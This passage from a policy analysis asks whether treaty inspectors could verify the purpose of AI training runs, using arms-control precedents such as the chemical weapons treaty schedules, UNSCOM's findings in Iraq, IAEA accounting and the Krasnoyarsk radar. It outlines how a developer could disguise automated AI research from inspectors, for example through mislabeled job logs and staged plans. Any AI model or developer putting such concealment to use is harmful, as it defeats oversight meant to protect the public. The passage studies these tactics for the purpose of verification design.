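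Nobody seriously believes that AI companies make assistants only because they fail at some other goal. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people rule out such readings with "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they act, which observation alone can't supply. People often agree about one another's motives because they share these assumptions, but rival governments may not share them. If one government assumes that a large AI company is after profit and the other that it does what its government wants, they could study the same complete records of the example run and reach opposite conclusions without either making a logical error.

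### Why arms control works for some dual-use technologies

Arms control negotiators have long dealt with this problem in hardware. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies over 29 historical episodes to see how dual use had affected attempts to limit them. They focus on two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which depends on the technology's physical characteristics, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, inspectors checking one thing will also see a great deal else.

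| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements that avoid or restrict inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: no agreements |

Rockets changed position in this table between 1964 and the early 1970s. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened silos, while space launchers had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

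Anti-satellite weapons were harder to tell apart from civilian spacecraft. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite could either repair it or wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans considered it civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this, and three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration warned that the inspections needed for a ban could reveal too much about other American activities in space.

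Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner of the table the "dead zone", and expect military AI to fall into it. AI training looks bad by their criteria, because the two versions of the example run use identical chips and share nearly all of their development, and conversion takes one instruction to the finished model. But the historical evidence for the dead zone is thin. Only five episodes fall into it, one of which is motor vehicles, and the Biological Weapons Convention is a partial exception because it is an agreement without a verification protocol. The study also excludes technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, and AI training resembles those more than it resembles a weapon such as a torpedo.

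*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large-scale AI computing between ballistic missiles and biotechnology. A training cluster is an industrial installation with thousands of chips, conspicuous power and cooling needs, and a concentrated supply chain. These features make it fairly easy to establish that somebody is doing a large training run, but they give little help in determining what kind it is.

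### Access that reveals too much

If the evidence from outside a data center is too weak, inspectors can ask to see more. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why the host may refuse even when it is complying. In their mathematical model, one state might arm in secret and the other might monitor it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep to the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions. When monitoring reveals nothing except compliance, a deal is always possible in the model, however great the temptation to cheat.

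Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing weapons programs and guarding Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and this misreading contributed to the 2003 war. The case illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point well, because the obstruction was consistent with either hiding weapons or protecting Saddam, and the officials assumed it was the former.

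Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but reached no agreement on aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Inspections might have solved this problem, but Britain feared they would expose how poorly prepared it was. Coe and Vaynman mention the alternative of banning all motorised vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would then not have had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, but the ban would clearly have hurt the economy. Rules on the capability or scale of AI models follow the same reasoning, since they restrict some harmless training runs so that nobody has to determine a run's purpose.

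In negotiating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The negotiators settled for narrower access. For example, a sensor at a missile factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the others. Engineers might build something similar for AI training, but they would first have to find a measurable difference between the two purposes.

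To judge the purpose of the example run, an inspector would want the training data, the post-training tasks and the company's internal plans, which are among the things a company most wants to keep from competitors. Daley notes that even regular reports of chip use could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival could store the reports and extract more from them later with better AI. A state that fears this will restrict access, which leaves doubts that domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand still more access. Daley's remedy is "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system itself separates the answer about compliance from everything else and lets the host check what it collected. Daley concedes that it is a conjecture whether this would work against a determined state.

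Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm. A footnote adds that a modest rate would not change their results much, but a higher one would make deals harder to sustain, because a state might comply and still be punished. The imaginary inspectors of the 40 runs would raise 3.9 false alarms a year for every 0.8 genuine detections, which may be high enough to have that effect.

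### Errors when the penalty is sabotage

How much error to accept is a political decision. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley observes that neither number came from a technical expert. Such bargaining is riskier for governments under MAIM, where rivals answer threatening AI projects with sabotage.

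Let p be the chance that a run is forbidden. If attacking it would reliably stop it, a government that weighs only expected costs will attack when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a needless attack

Suppose the government considers missing a forbidden run 100 times as bad as a needless attack. It will then attack any run with more than about a 1% chance of being forbidden. With the better inspectors of the earlier example, it attacks the 4.7 runs they flag in an average year and spares the 35 or so they clear, which each have a 0.6% chance of being forbidden. If the violator imitates a commercial run, that chance is 2.4% even for a cleared run, so the government attacks all 40 runs and inspection protects nobody, including the honest companies that cooperated with it.

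In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warned that governments could mistake acceptable AI projects for dangerous ones or miss dangerous ones. In one example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, but China is preparing a national cloud computing service. In another, American spies overlook a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first. Arnold doubts that either government would tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones both accurately and in time. Chips and data centers are poor guides to progress when better algorithms can substitute for them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 with a model that surprised American officials. Progress may also come in sudden bursts, across many laboratories at once, and the spying needed to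 follow it may provoke a conflict. Each side might then attack first because it expects the other to.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied a month later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers. Even without MAIM, states would spy on one another and consider preventive attacks. MAIM would at least add verification, regular talks about which activities are unacceptable, and responses that start mild and escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react.

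Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM would not make anyone's data centers easier to interpret. The escalation ladder is valuable because it limits the harm from a wrong judgment. A 17% chance that a training run is forbidden justifies demanding an explanation, but not launching a missile. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest tying the threat to a specific activity, AI systems designing their successors without people, which gives inspectors something more definite to look for than a motive.

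But the ladder depends on each state reading the other correctly at every step. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a rival hardens its data centers and refuses to be transparent despite repeated warnings, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". American officials drew a similar inference when Saddam Hussein kept inspectors out of his palaces. A state that expects sabotage, though, has good reason to harden its data centers and keep foreigners out, whatever it is training.

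## How weapons treaties have dealt with purpose

Much of what weapons treaties regulate also has peaceful uses, so their drafters had to decide how to treat purpose. In the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, and in nuclear safeguards, they kept purpose in the rule but judged it largely by quantities. In the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, they limited the power of radars but exempted some purposes, such as tracking objects in space. They also spent decades trying to separate peaceful nuclear explosions from weapons tests, then gave up and banned both.

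### Chemicals and germs in suspicious quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997, makes purpose part of the definition of a weapon. Under Article II, toxic chemicals are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical attack.

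The exemption for permitted purposes holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", so a government could not fill a warehouse with nerve agent and call it medical research. An inspector can identify a chemical and weigh it without knowing what anyone intends. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production* illustrates why type matters as well as quantity with the example of police, who may use some toxic chemicals but could not justify nerve gas as a way of catching escaped prisoners.

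Specialists call this provision the general purpose criterion. Its great advantage is that it covers chemicals that were unknown when governments signed the treaty. In *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, Pearson (2002) used it to argue, against claims of a loophole, that the treaty already banned novichoks, a family of Soviet nerve agents then missing from its lists, because they were toxic and had no permitted use.

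Inspectors need something narrower to work from, so the CWC gives them three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. A plant that handles more than a tonne of it a year must declare this. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Plants must declare production of it above 30 tonnes a year. Inspectors visit some of the declared plants and compare what they find with the declarations.

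The ban is therefore much wider than the routine inspections. Pearson writes that the schedules were never meant to be complete and never could be, but the U.S. government expected most countries to concentrate on them anyway. By 2002, participants in the workshop Pearson reported on saw an "unfortunate trend" towards reading the treaty narrowly. Governments also disagreed about declarations of purpose. When a company sells certain chemicals to a country outside the treaty, it needs a certificate stating what the buyer will do with them. According to UNIDIR's *Disarmament Forum* (2002), a journal of the UN's disarmament research institute, governments argued for quite some time over what kind of certificate was acceptable and who should issue it.

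The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has similar wording. It bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. But it has no schedules and no inspectors, and talks on adding a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Because foreigners could not go in and measure types and quantities, the rule was little use against the Soviet Union, which joined the convention and ran an enormous biological weapons program. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued about whether this was true until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

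### Iraq's 39 tons of growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, whose inspectors went into Iraq to find and destroy its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq said it had never had a biological weapons program, only ten people doing basic research for the military.

UNSCOM's best evidence to the contrary was growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use a little of it to identify infections, and a weapons plant uses it by the drum. In 1988 an Iraqi import agency had bought a great deal of it, supposedly for hospitals. A report that the United Nations (1995) issued in April 1995 compares the purchase with what hospitals need:

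| | Hospital use | Iraq's purchase in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Under 200 kg a year | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Packaging | 0.1 to 1 kg, because an opened package spoils quickly | Drums of 25 to 100 kg |
| Kinds | A wide range | A select few, suited to growing anthrax and botulinum |

Iraq's hospitals used about 200 kg a year, so the purchase would have lasted them 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years, enough time for the hospitals to use about a ton. Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake, but it had bought more in 1989 and 1990. Throughout this period, the Ministry of Health bought normal amounts in small packages through its own import office.

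The inspectors found 22 tons of the medium in storage, which left 17 missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it and all the paperwork after the war. By this account, none had gone to places without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq produced documents to support its account and later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

The inspectors found similar mismatches in Iraq's buildings and equipment. Iraq said that its Al Hakam plant made animal feed, but the design included costly air filters that only a germ laboratory would need. Iraq had also bought a dryer that produced particles of 1 to 10 thousandths of a millimetre, a good size for spreading germs through the air but the wrong size for the biological pesticide Iraq said it was making. Iraq had falsified the certificate stating where one of Al Hakam's fermenters would go.

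From this evidence the UN concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the supplies to make biological weapons and had already used some of them for that purpose. It did not claim to have proved intent. Iraq admitted to the weapons work in stages, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*. On July 1, 1995, it admitted to an offensive program but denied having put any germs into weapons. In August, Hussein Kamel, the general who had run Iraq's weapons industry, fled the country, and Iraq then admitted that it had put germs into weapons.

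The Iraqi case is the best precedent for inferring purpose from quantities, but it depended on unusual advantages. Hospitals' needs were small and easy to estimate, so the excess was unmistakable. Former suppliers told UNSCOM what they had sold, as the United Nations (2003) later acknowledged, so the inspectors did not have to rely on Iraq's own accounts. Iraq had also just lost a war and had little choice about letting inspectors in.

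Even so, inspectors who find that material is missing cannot tell from that alone where it went. One former worker in the program told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, that about 550 kg of the "lost" medium had gone into anthrax that Iraq never declared. Iraq maintained that it had secretly destroyed its germs, munitions and records without inspectors present. The United Nations (1999) reported that it could not draw up a balance for the biological program because it had no firm figures for what Iraq had made or what had become of it. Unexplained quantities had led inspectors to a real program in 1995, but in 2003 such gaps helped mislead many governments into believing that Iraq had hidden weapons. The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles.

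UNSCOM's biological monitors also had to watch many innocent sites, such as breweries and university laboratories, because the dual-use equipment there could be used to grow anthrax. By 1998, FAS reports, 11 monitors were responsible for 1,335 tagged items.

### Nuclear material and "purposes unknown"

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). INFCIRC/153 (1972), the IAEA's model for these inspection agreements, covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. Under paragraph 28, inspections aim to detect in time any diversion of significant quantities of this material for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown".

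Those last words spare inspectors from having to prove what a government intended. They are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb, as Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, points out, and a rule that required such proof would seldom catch anyone. What inspectors can do is check the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg. It should end the year with 520 kg. If inspectors measure 510 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for. This is a serious discrepancy, because the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. The inspectors would ask the plant's managers where the missing plutonium is rather than what anyone wanted it for.

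The method depends on accurate measurement. A large plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore adds cameras and seals, which show whether anyone has moved material between measurements.

The IAEA needs more than puzzlement to condemn a country under "purposes unknown". Carlson argues that diversion must be more likely than not, and that the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the country offers. But under paragraph 19 the agency's board may report a country to the Security Council if inspectors are "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so a lack of proof may not protect a country that refuses to explain itself. By 2022 the IAEA had reported six countries: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

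Purpose is still hard to verify under the NPT, which forbids nuclear explosives but allows other military uses of nuclear material, such as submarine fuel. Under paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, a country can take material out of normal inspection for such a use. It must promise not to make explosives with the material and tell the IAEA how much is involved, but the IAEA has no right to classified information about the activity. While the fuel is in the submarine, the agency relies largely on the country's word about what it is for.

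The other difficulty is undeclared material. Baker (2023) reviewed the record of nuclear inspections in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and found that the original system, built around declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while under inspection. Governments responded by giving the IAEA wider access, and Baker knows of no major failure where that stronger system applies.

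### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The United States and the Soviet Union took a different approach in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited each side's defenses against long-range missiles. These defenses need large radars to track incoming warheads. Because the radars take years to build, limiting them would give each side plenty of warning if the other began a nationwide defense.

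Agreed Statement F, an attachment to the treaty, therefore capped the strength of phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically (*Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty*, 1972). It limited a radar's "potential", defined as its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, to three million. A radar emitting 30,000 watts through an antenna of 100 square metres would just reach the limit.

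This was a scale rule, but it exempted some radars, including those "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space". Radars that gave early warning of a missile attack could also exceed the limit, but new ones had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. The legality of a powerful radar deep inside the Soviet Union therefore depended on whether it tracked satellites or watched for missiles.

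In mid-1983, American intelligence found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. Bunn (1990) explains in *The ABM Treaty and National Security* why the Americans didn't believe this. The radar closely resembled eight Soviet early-warning radars. Its antennas faced northeast at the angle needed to detect missiles coming over the horizon, and its beam would fill the main gap in the Soviet warning network. Nobody could give a convincing reason for tracking satellites with that design from that place.

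Soviet officials also knew this. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because it faced inward. Katayev (1986) also wrote that the Americans had heard many explanations about space and disputed them.

In 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop construction if the United States gave up two early-warning radars, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, which it said also broke the treaty. The United States replied that it was only modernizing old radars. In September 1987 the Soviet Union let a team from Congress visit the site, and the next month it suspended construction. That November six senior Soviet officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM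 Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987), which suggested that, as a last resort, the Soviet Union could dismantle the equipment if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years.

In 1988 the Soviet Union also proposed that the two countries tell each other the purpose of any large radar before building it, and agree on features to distinguish missile-defense radars from other kinds. The Soviets then transferred the Krasnoyarsk radar to their Academy of Sciences as a space research center, but the United States still demanded its complete destruction. By then the argument was partly about pride. *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, in the Los Angeles Times, quoted an ambassador who said that the Americans were determined to extract an admission and the Soviets were equally determined not to make one.

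The Soviet Union agreed unconditionally in September 1989 to dismantle the radar. In October, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station had been an open violation of the treaty. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

The Americans were right from the start that the radar was not built to track objects in space, as its location and design showed. But the treaty exempted space-tracking radars, so the Soviet Union could keep claiming that purpose. The dispute lasted six years and ended only after Soviet foreign policy changed. The Reagan and Bush administrations also read too much into the radar, seeing it as a sign that the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide missile defense. Bunn rejects this because the radar's low frequency made it poor at guiding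 interceptors and easy for nuclear blasts to blind. Congressional visitors found that the building had fragile windows and depended on outside power, which made little sense if it was meant to manage a nuclear battle. The Soviet Union most likely chose the site to save money, since filling the gap in its radar coverage legally would have meant building one or two radars in the far northeast, a long way from major transport routes.

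### How negotiators gave up on peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1950s and 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbors and to release natural gas from rock. The Soviet Union eventually set off more than a hundred such explosions for civilian purposes. It used one to create a reservoir and others to put out burning gas wells.

The NPT bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose, because a device for digging a harbor can also be used as a weapon. Article II covers "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", and Article I bars the nuclear powers from giving these countries either. In return, Article V promised that the nuclear powers would provide peaceful explosions at low cost, so a country could have a canal dug without possessing the explosive. No country took up the offer.

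India's 1974 nuclear test showed why the wording mattered. India, which had not signed the NPT, exploded a nuclear device underground, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada and the United States thought the result was the same as a bomb test, and Canada cut off nuclear cooperation.

The two superpowers still wanted to keep the option of peaceful nuclear explosions for themselves. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and left peaceful explosions to a separate treaty. That created a loophole, since a weapons designer could learn from a 500-kiloton explosion whatever its official purpose. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 closed it by applying the same 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion, so calling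 a test peaceful no longer allowed a bigger one. Several charges totaling up to 1,500 kilotons could go off together for a large digging project, but only if the other side could measure each one, and the treaty provided for observers at the site.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 dropped the distinction between peaceful and military explosions. It forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". China had wanted to keep peaceful explosions legal but settled for a clause that allows a later conference to reconsider them. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and any amendment would have to "preclude any military benefits". Nobody had found a way to do this, so the clause is unlikely ever to be used.

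Verification became much simpler as a result. Hundreds of monitoring stations now detect explosions in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. It would be hard to tell from their data alone whether an explosion was for mining or for weapons research, but the treaty doesn't require this. The treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Eight of them had not when Baker wrote in 2023, and Russia withdrew its ratification later that year. The dispute has also moved from the purpose of an explosion to what counts as one, since the United States has accused Russia of tests too small for the stations to detect.

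### "Capable of" and "designed to be capable of"

A few words can decide whether a rule depends on purpose. In June 2010 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1929, which barred Iran from any activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". In July 2015, as part of the agreement to limit Iran's nuclear program, the Council adopted Resolution 2231 to replace it. The new resolution "called upon" Iran to avoid activity related to missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons".

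Resolution 1929 stayed in force until January 2016, so Iran tested missiles under both that resolution and its replacement within a few months. In October 2015 it launched the Emad. A UN panel of experts estimated that the missile could carry at least a tonne for at least 1,000 kilometres, which was enough for a nuclear warhead. The panel concluded that Iran had violated Resolution 1929, without having to work out why Iran had built the missile.

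Iran launched more missiles in March 2016, when the new wording applied. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that these too were inherently capable of delivering nuclear weapons. They relied on an existing export-control standard that treats a missile as a serious concern if it can carry 500 kg for 300 kilometres. Iran replied that it had designed its missiles for conventional warheads, so the resolution did not cover them. Russia's ambassador added that nobody can violate a request. The Council could not agree on whether Iran had done anything wrong, and the same argument followed Iran's launch of a space rocket in 2017.

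The new wording replaced a binding rule with a request as well as adding the word "designed", so its weakness can't be attributed to "designed" alone. A binding rule about design might have worked better, but inspectors would still have had to find out what Iranian engineers intended, which they could not determine from the missile alone. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered a 30-day process to restore the older resolutions, including 1929. These returned in late September, though Russia, China and Iran deny that this has any legal effect.

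The phrase "capable of" can cover far too much, so the CWC's drafters avoided it. They banned munitions "specifically designed" to release toxic chemicals, which, as the U.S. government explains, leaves out ordinary artillery and aircraft that could also deliver them. A ban on everything capable of delivering a chemical weapon would have required signatories to give up those as well.

The ABM Treaty took a third approach by forbidding both sides to test ordinary air-defense equipment "in an ABM mode". The American delegation explained in April 1972 that this would include, for example, flying an interceptor missile against a target that moved like a long-range ballistic missile. Compliance therefore depended on what each side did with the equipment on a test range, where the other side could watch, rather than on what the equipment was for. When the Soviet Union used air-defense radars during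 missile tests at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, the Americans objected and the Soviets soon stopped. The two sides agreed on a fuller definition in 1978, and Bunn reports no known violations of it by 1990.

### What these methods needed, and what AI training lacks

Quantity checks worked where the permitted purpose had an obvious limit. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kg of growth medium a year, so 39 tons was clearly far more than they needed. Commercial AI has no such limit, because a company that wants to sell a better assistant can always use more computing. The size of the example run is therefore consistent with a commercial purpose, and so would be a run ten times as large, if the company could raise the money.

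Nuclear accounting also depends on the material being in only one place at a time. If 10 kg of plutonium goes into a bomb, the plant is 10 kg short. The nearest equivalent in AI is chip time, which inspectors could try to account for in a similar way. But a trained model can be copied. A company can serve customers with one copy of the weights and do AI research with another, and the accounts for the training run will show no discrepancy.

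The IAEA's phrase "purposes unknown" puts pressure on a government that can't account for its nuclear material. It would do the same to a company that couldn't explain how it had used 100,000 chips for 90 days. But the company in the example run can truthfully say that it was training a general model that it plans to sell. The phrase is useful when there is no credible peaceful explanation, but AI training has one, even though it is incomplete.

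The Americans could tell that the story about Krasnoyarsk was false because a radar's purpose affects its location, orientation and frequency. A developer's purpose leaves few such traces in pretraining, as the two companies' nearly identical plans showed. If a treaty limited the size of training runs but exempted those "for commercial purposes", almost every developer could claim the exemption, and inspectors would have no comparable physical evidence to check the claim against.

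All of these methods also need inspectors. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) analysed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with many parties used an international body's inspectors in 47% of cases, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries inspecting each other. All ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar means of surveillance came from two-party treaties. The analysis came out of a two-day workshop and shows what negotiators chose, which may not be what worked best.

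On this evidence, an agreement between only the United States and China would probably have each country inspect the other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues are more interested in a treaty with many members. They propose a new organization that would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. They want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, because governments are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally and existing rights to demand a special inspection often go unused.

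They also see three weaknesses in the comparison with arms control. The first is dual use. Sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. (Sarin is an easy case, since many of the chemicals the OPCW monitors have civilian uses, and for those the treaty relies on declarations and thresholds.) The second is pay. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The third is speed. The CWC's inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work, but AI changes so much every 6 to 24 months that inspectors would have to keep revising theirs.

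Baker is more hopeful, arguing that with enough preparation the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame. But neither of the rules Baker has in mind bans training for a particular purpose. One would stop the training of a model that reached a set level of hacking ability on an objective test. The other would require developers to use certain safety measures when training models for autonomous weapons. Although the second rule applies to models for a particular use, inspectors would check how developers trained them. Baker's optimism therefore gives little support to a rule against training a model in order to automate AI research.

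Countries could agree to ban all nuclear explosions largely because peaceful ones had proved to have little value. The American program ended in the 1970s without a commercial success, and ordinary explosives and drilling could do most of the same jobs. A ban on large general-purpose AI training runs, regardless of purpose, would be as easy to state and would also spare inspectors from having to judge purpose. But it would take away the main product of some of the world's largest companies, and their governments would want a great deal in return.

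## Checking the declared purpose of an AI training run

Suppose a treaty contains the specimen purpose rule, which forbids training a model in order to automate AI research. In January, the company behind the example run declares that the run will produce the base model for an office assistant, that the assistant will go on sale on June 15, and that nobody will use the model for AI research. Inspectors list what they would expect to find if the declaration is true, then compare the list with the company's records.

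The declaration has to be this specific because "a general model for sale" would describe nearly every large run and leave inspectors with nothing to check. Most leading companies already could not honestly make the promise about AI research, since their engineers use each model to build the next.

| Evidence | What inspectors would expect to find | Sense of purpose it bears on | How easily a company could stage it |
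|---|---|---|---|
| Planning documents and budgets | Sales forecasts that justify the cost | What the developer intends | Easily |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Accounts that agree with the declaration | What the developer intends, and sometimes how people use the model | Interviews fairly easily, whistleblowers hardly at all |
| Code and job logs | Programs and tasks suited to an office assistant | What the run optimises, and later how people use the model | With difficulty, if someone else also recorded the work |
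| Product plans | Prices, a launch date, likely customers | What the developer intends | Easily, and they may be genuine anyway |
| Allocation of chips after the run | Chips moving to customer service after May 29 | How people use the model | Only at great expense |

A company can write a second set of plans to show inspectors in a few weeks. Budgets are somewhat better evidence because lenders and tax authorities also rely on them, and lying to all of them is risky. If expected sales would cover only a third of a training run's cost, an inspector can ask what the company hopes to gain by spending the rest. The answer may not help much, since Google DeepMind's strategy chief has conceded that current revenue doesn't justify the industry's overall spending.

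Hundreds of people may work on a training run of this size, but few need to know what it is for. An engineer who keeps the chips running can truthfully tell inspectors that the company is training a general model. Executives who know more can rehearse their answers. Whistleblowers are more useful because the company has not prepared their testimony. Iraq, for example, admitted to filling weapons with biological agents only after Hussein Kamel, a senior official, defected. But inspectors can't arrange a defection, a government can threaten employees who talk, and an employee with a grievance may mistake a manager's idle remark for a plan.

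A data center's scheduling software keeps a job log of which program ran on which chips, when and for whom. Staff choose the job names, so a company could label a job "assistant-quality-14" when it consists of 40 AI agents rewriting the training code. Inspectors would therefore have to open the job and read what ran. They would learn little from the pretraining program, which would be the same for either purpose, and more from the training environments, which are the practice tasks used in post-training. They could also examine the training data and tests of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through the run.

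How a company uses its chips after the training run is the hardest evidence to fake, because a chip that is processing customers' queries can't run experiments at the same time. But inspectors can see this evidence only after the company has the trained model.

The best argument for purpose inspections is that faking all these records consistently would be much harder than faking one of them. Different people make the records for different reasons, and a false story has to fit every one. But a violator may have little to fake. A company that wants both to sell an assistant and to automate its research will have real sales forecasts, product plans and customers, and only has to hide its plan to automate research.

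### A year of computing with 40% unexplained

Inspectors can also check whether the declared activities account for all of the site's computing. Suppose they return a year after the run began and ask how the 100,000 chips spent their time. The site had 36.5 million chip-days available (one chip-day is one chip for one day), and the company's records give this balance:

| Use | Share of chip time | Chip-days | Equivalent for the whole site |
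|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training | 25% | 9.1 million | 91 days |
| Serving customers | 35% | 12.8 million | 128 days |
| Unexplained | 40% | 14.6 million | 146 days |

If the company had used the unexplained time for training, at the same 40% of rated speed, it could have performed another 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough to complete the example run once and more than half of it again, so the inspectors have good reason to ask how the company used that time.

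Suppose the company replies that chips stood idle or broken for 15 of the 40 percentage points, that its engineers used another 15 for small experiments, and that testing and post-training the assistant took the last 10. Inspectors could confirm the idle time from power readings. That leaves 25 points, as much computing as the declared run used. Every developer runs experiments and tests, but automated AI research would also consist largely of them. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to find out whether people or an AI designed the experiments and tests.

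The unexplained remainder is therefore weak evidence about purpose. Suppose 60% of honest companies and 80% of violators would have a remainder this large (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 1.3, which raises the chance that the run is forbidden from 2.5%, as in the earlier example of 40 runs, to about 3.3%. That increase justifies asking the company a question and perhaps making a second visit, but it doesn't justify sabotage or anything like it.

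A balance with no remainder wouldn't confirm the declared purpose either, because the "customers" might include the company's own researchers or another AI laboratory that rents the model for its research. The balance could also miss small amounts of computing that can matter. An error of 1% is 365,000 chip-days, or more than three and a half days of the whole site's time, while the 75 minutes of extra training in the earlier filtering example would be only 0.014% of the year.

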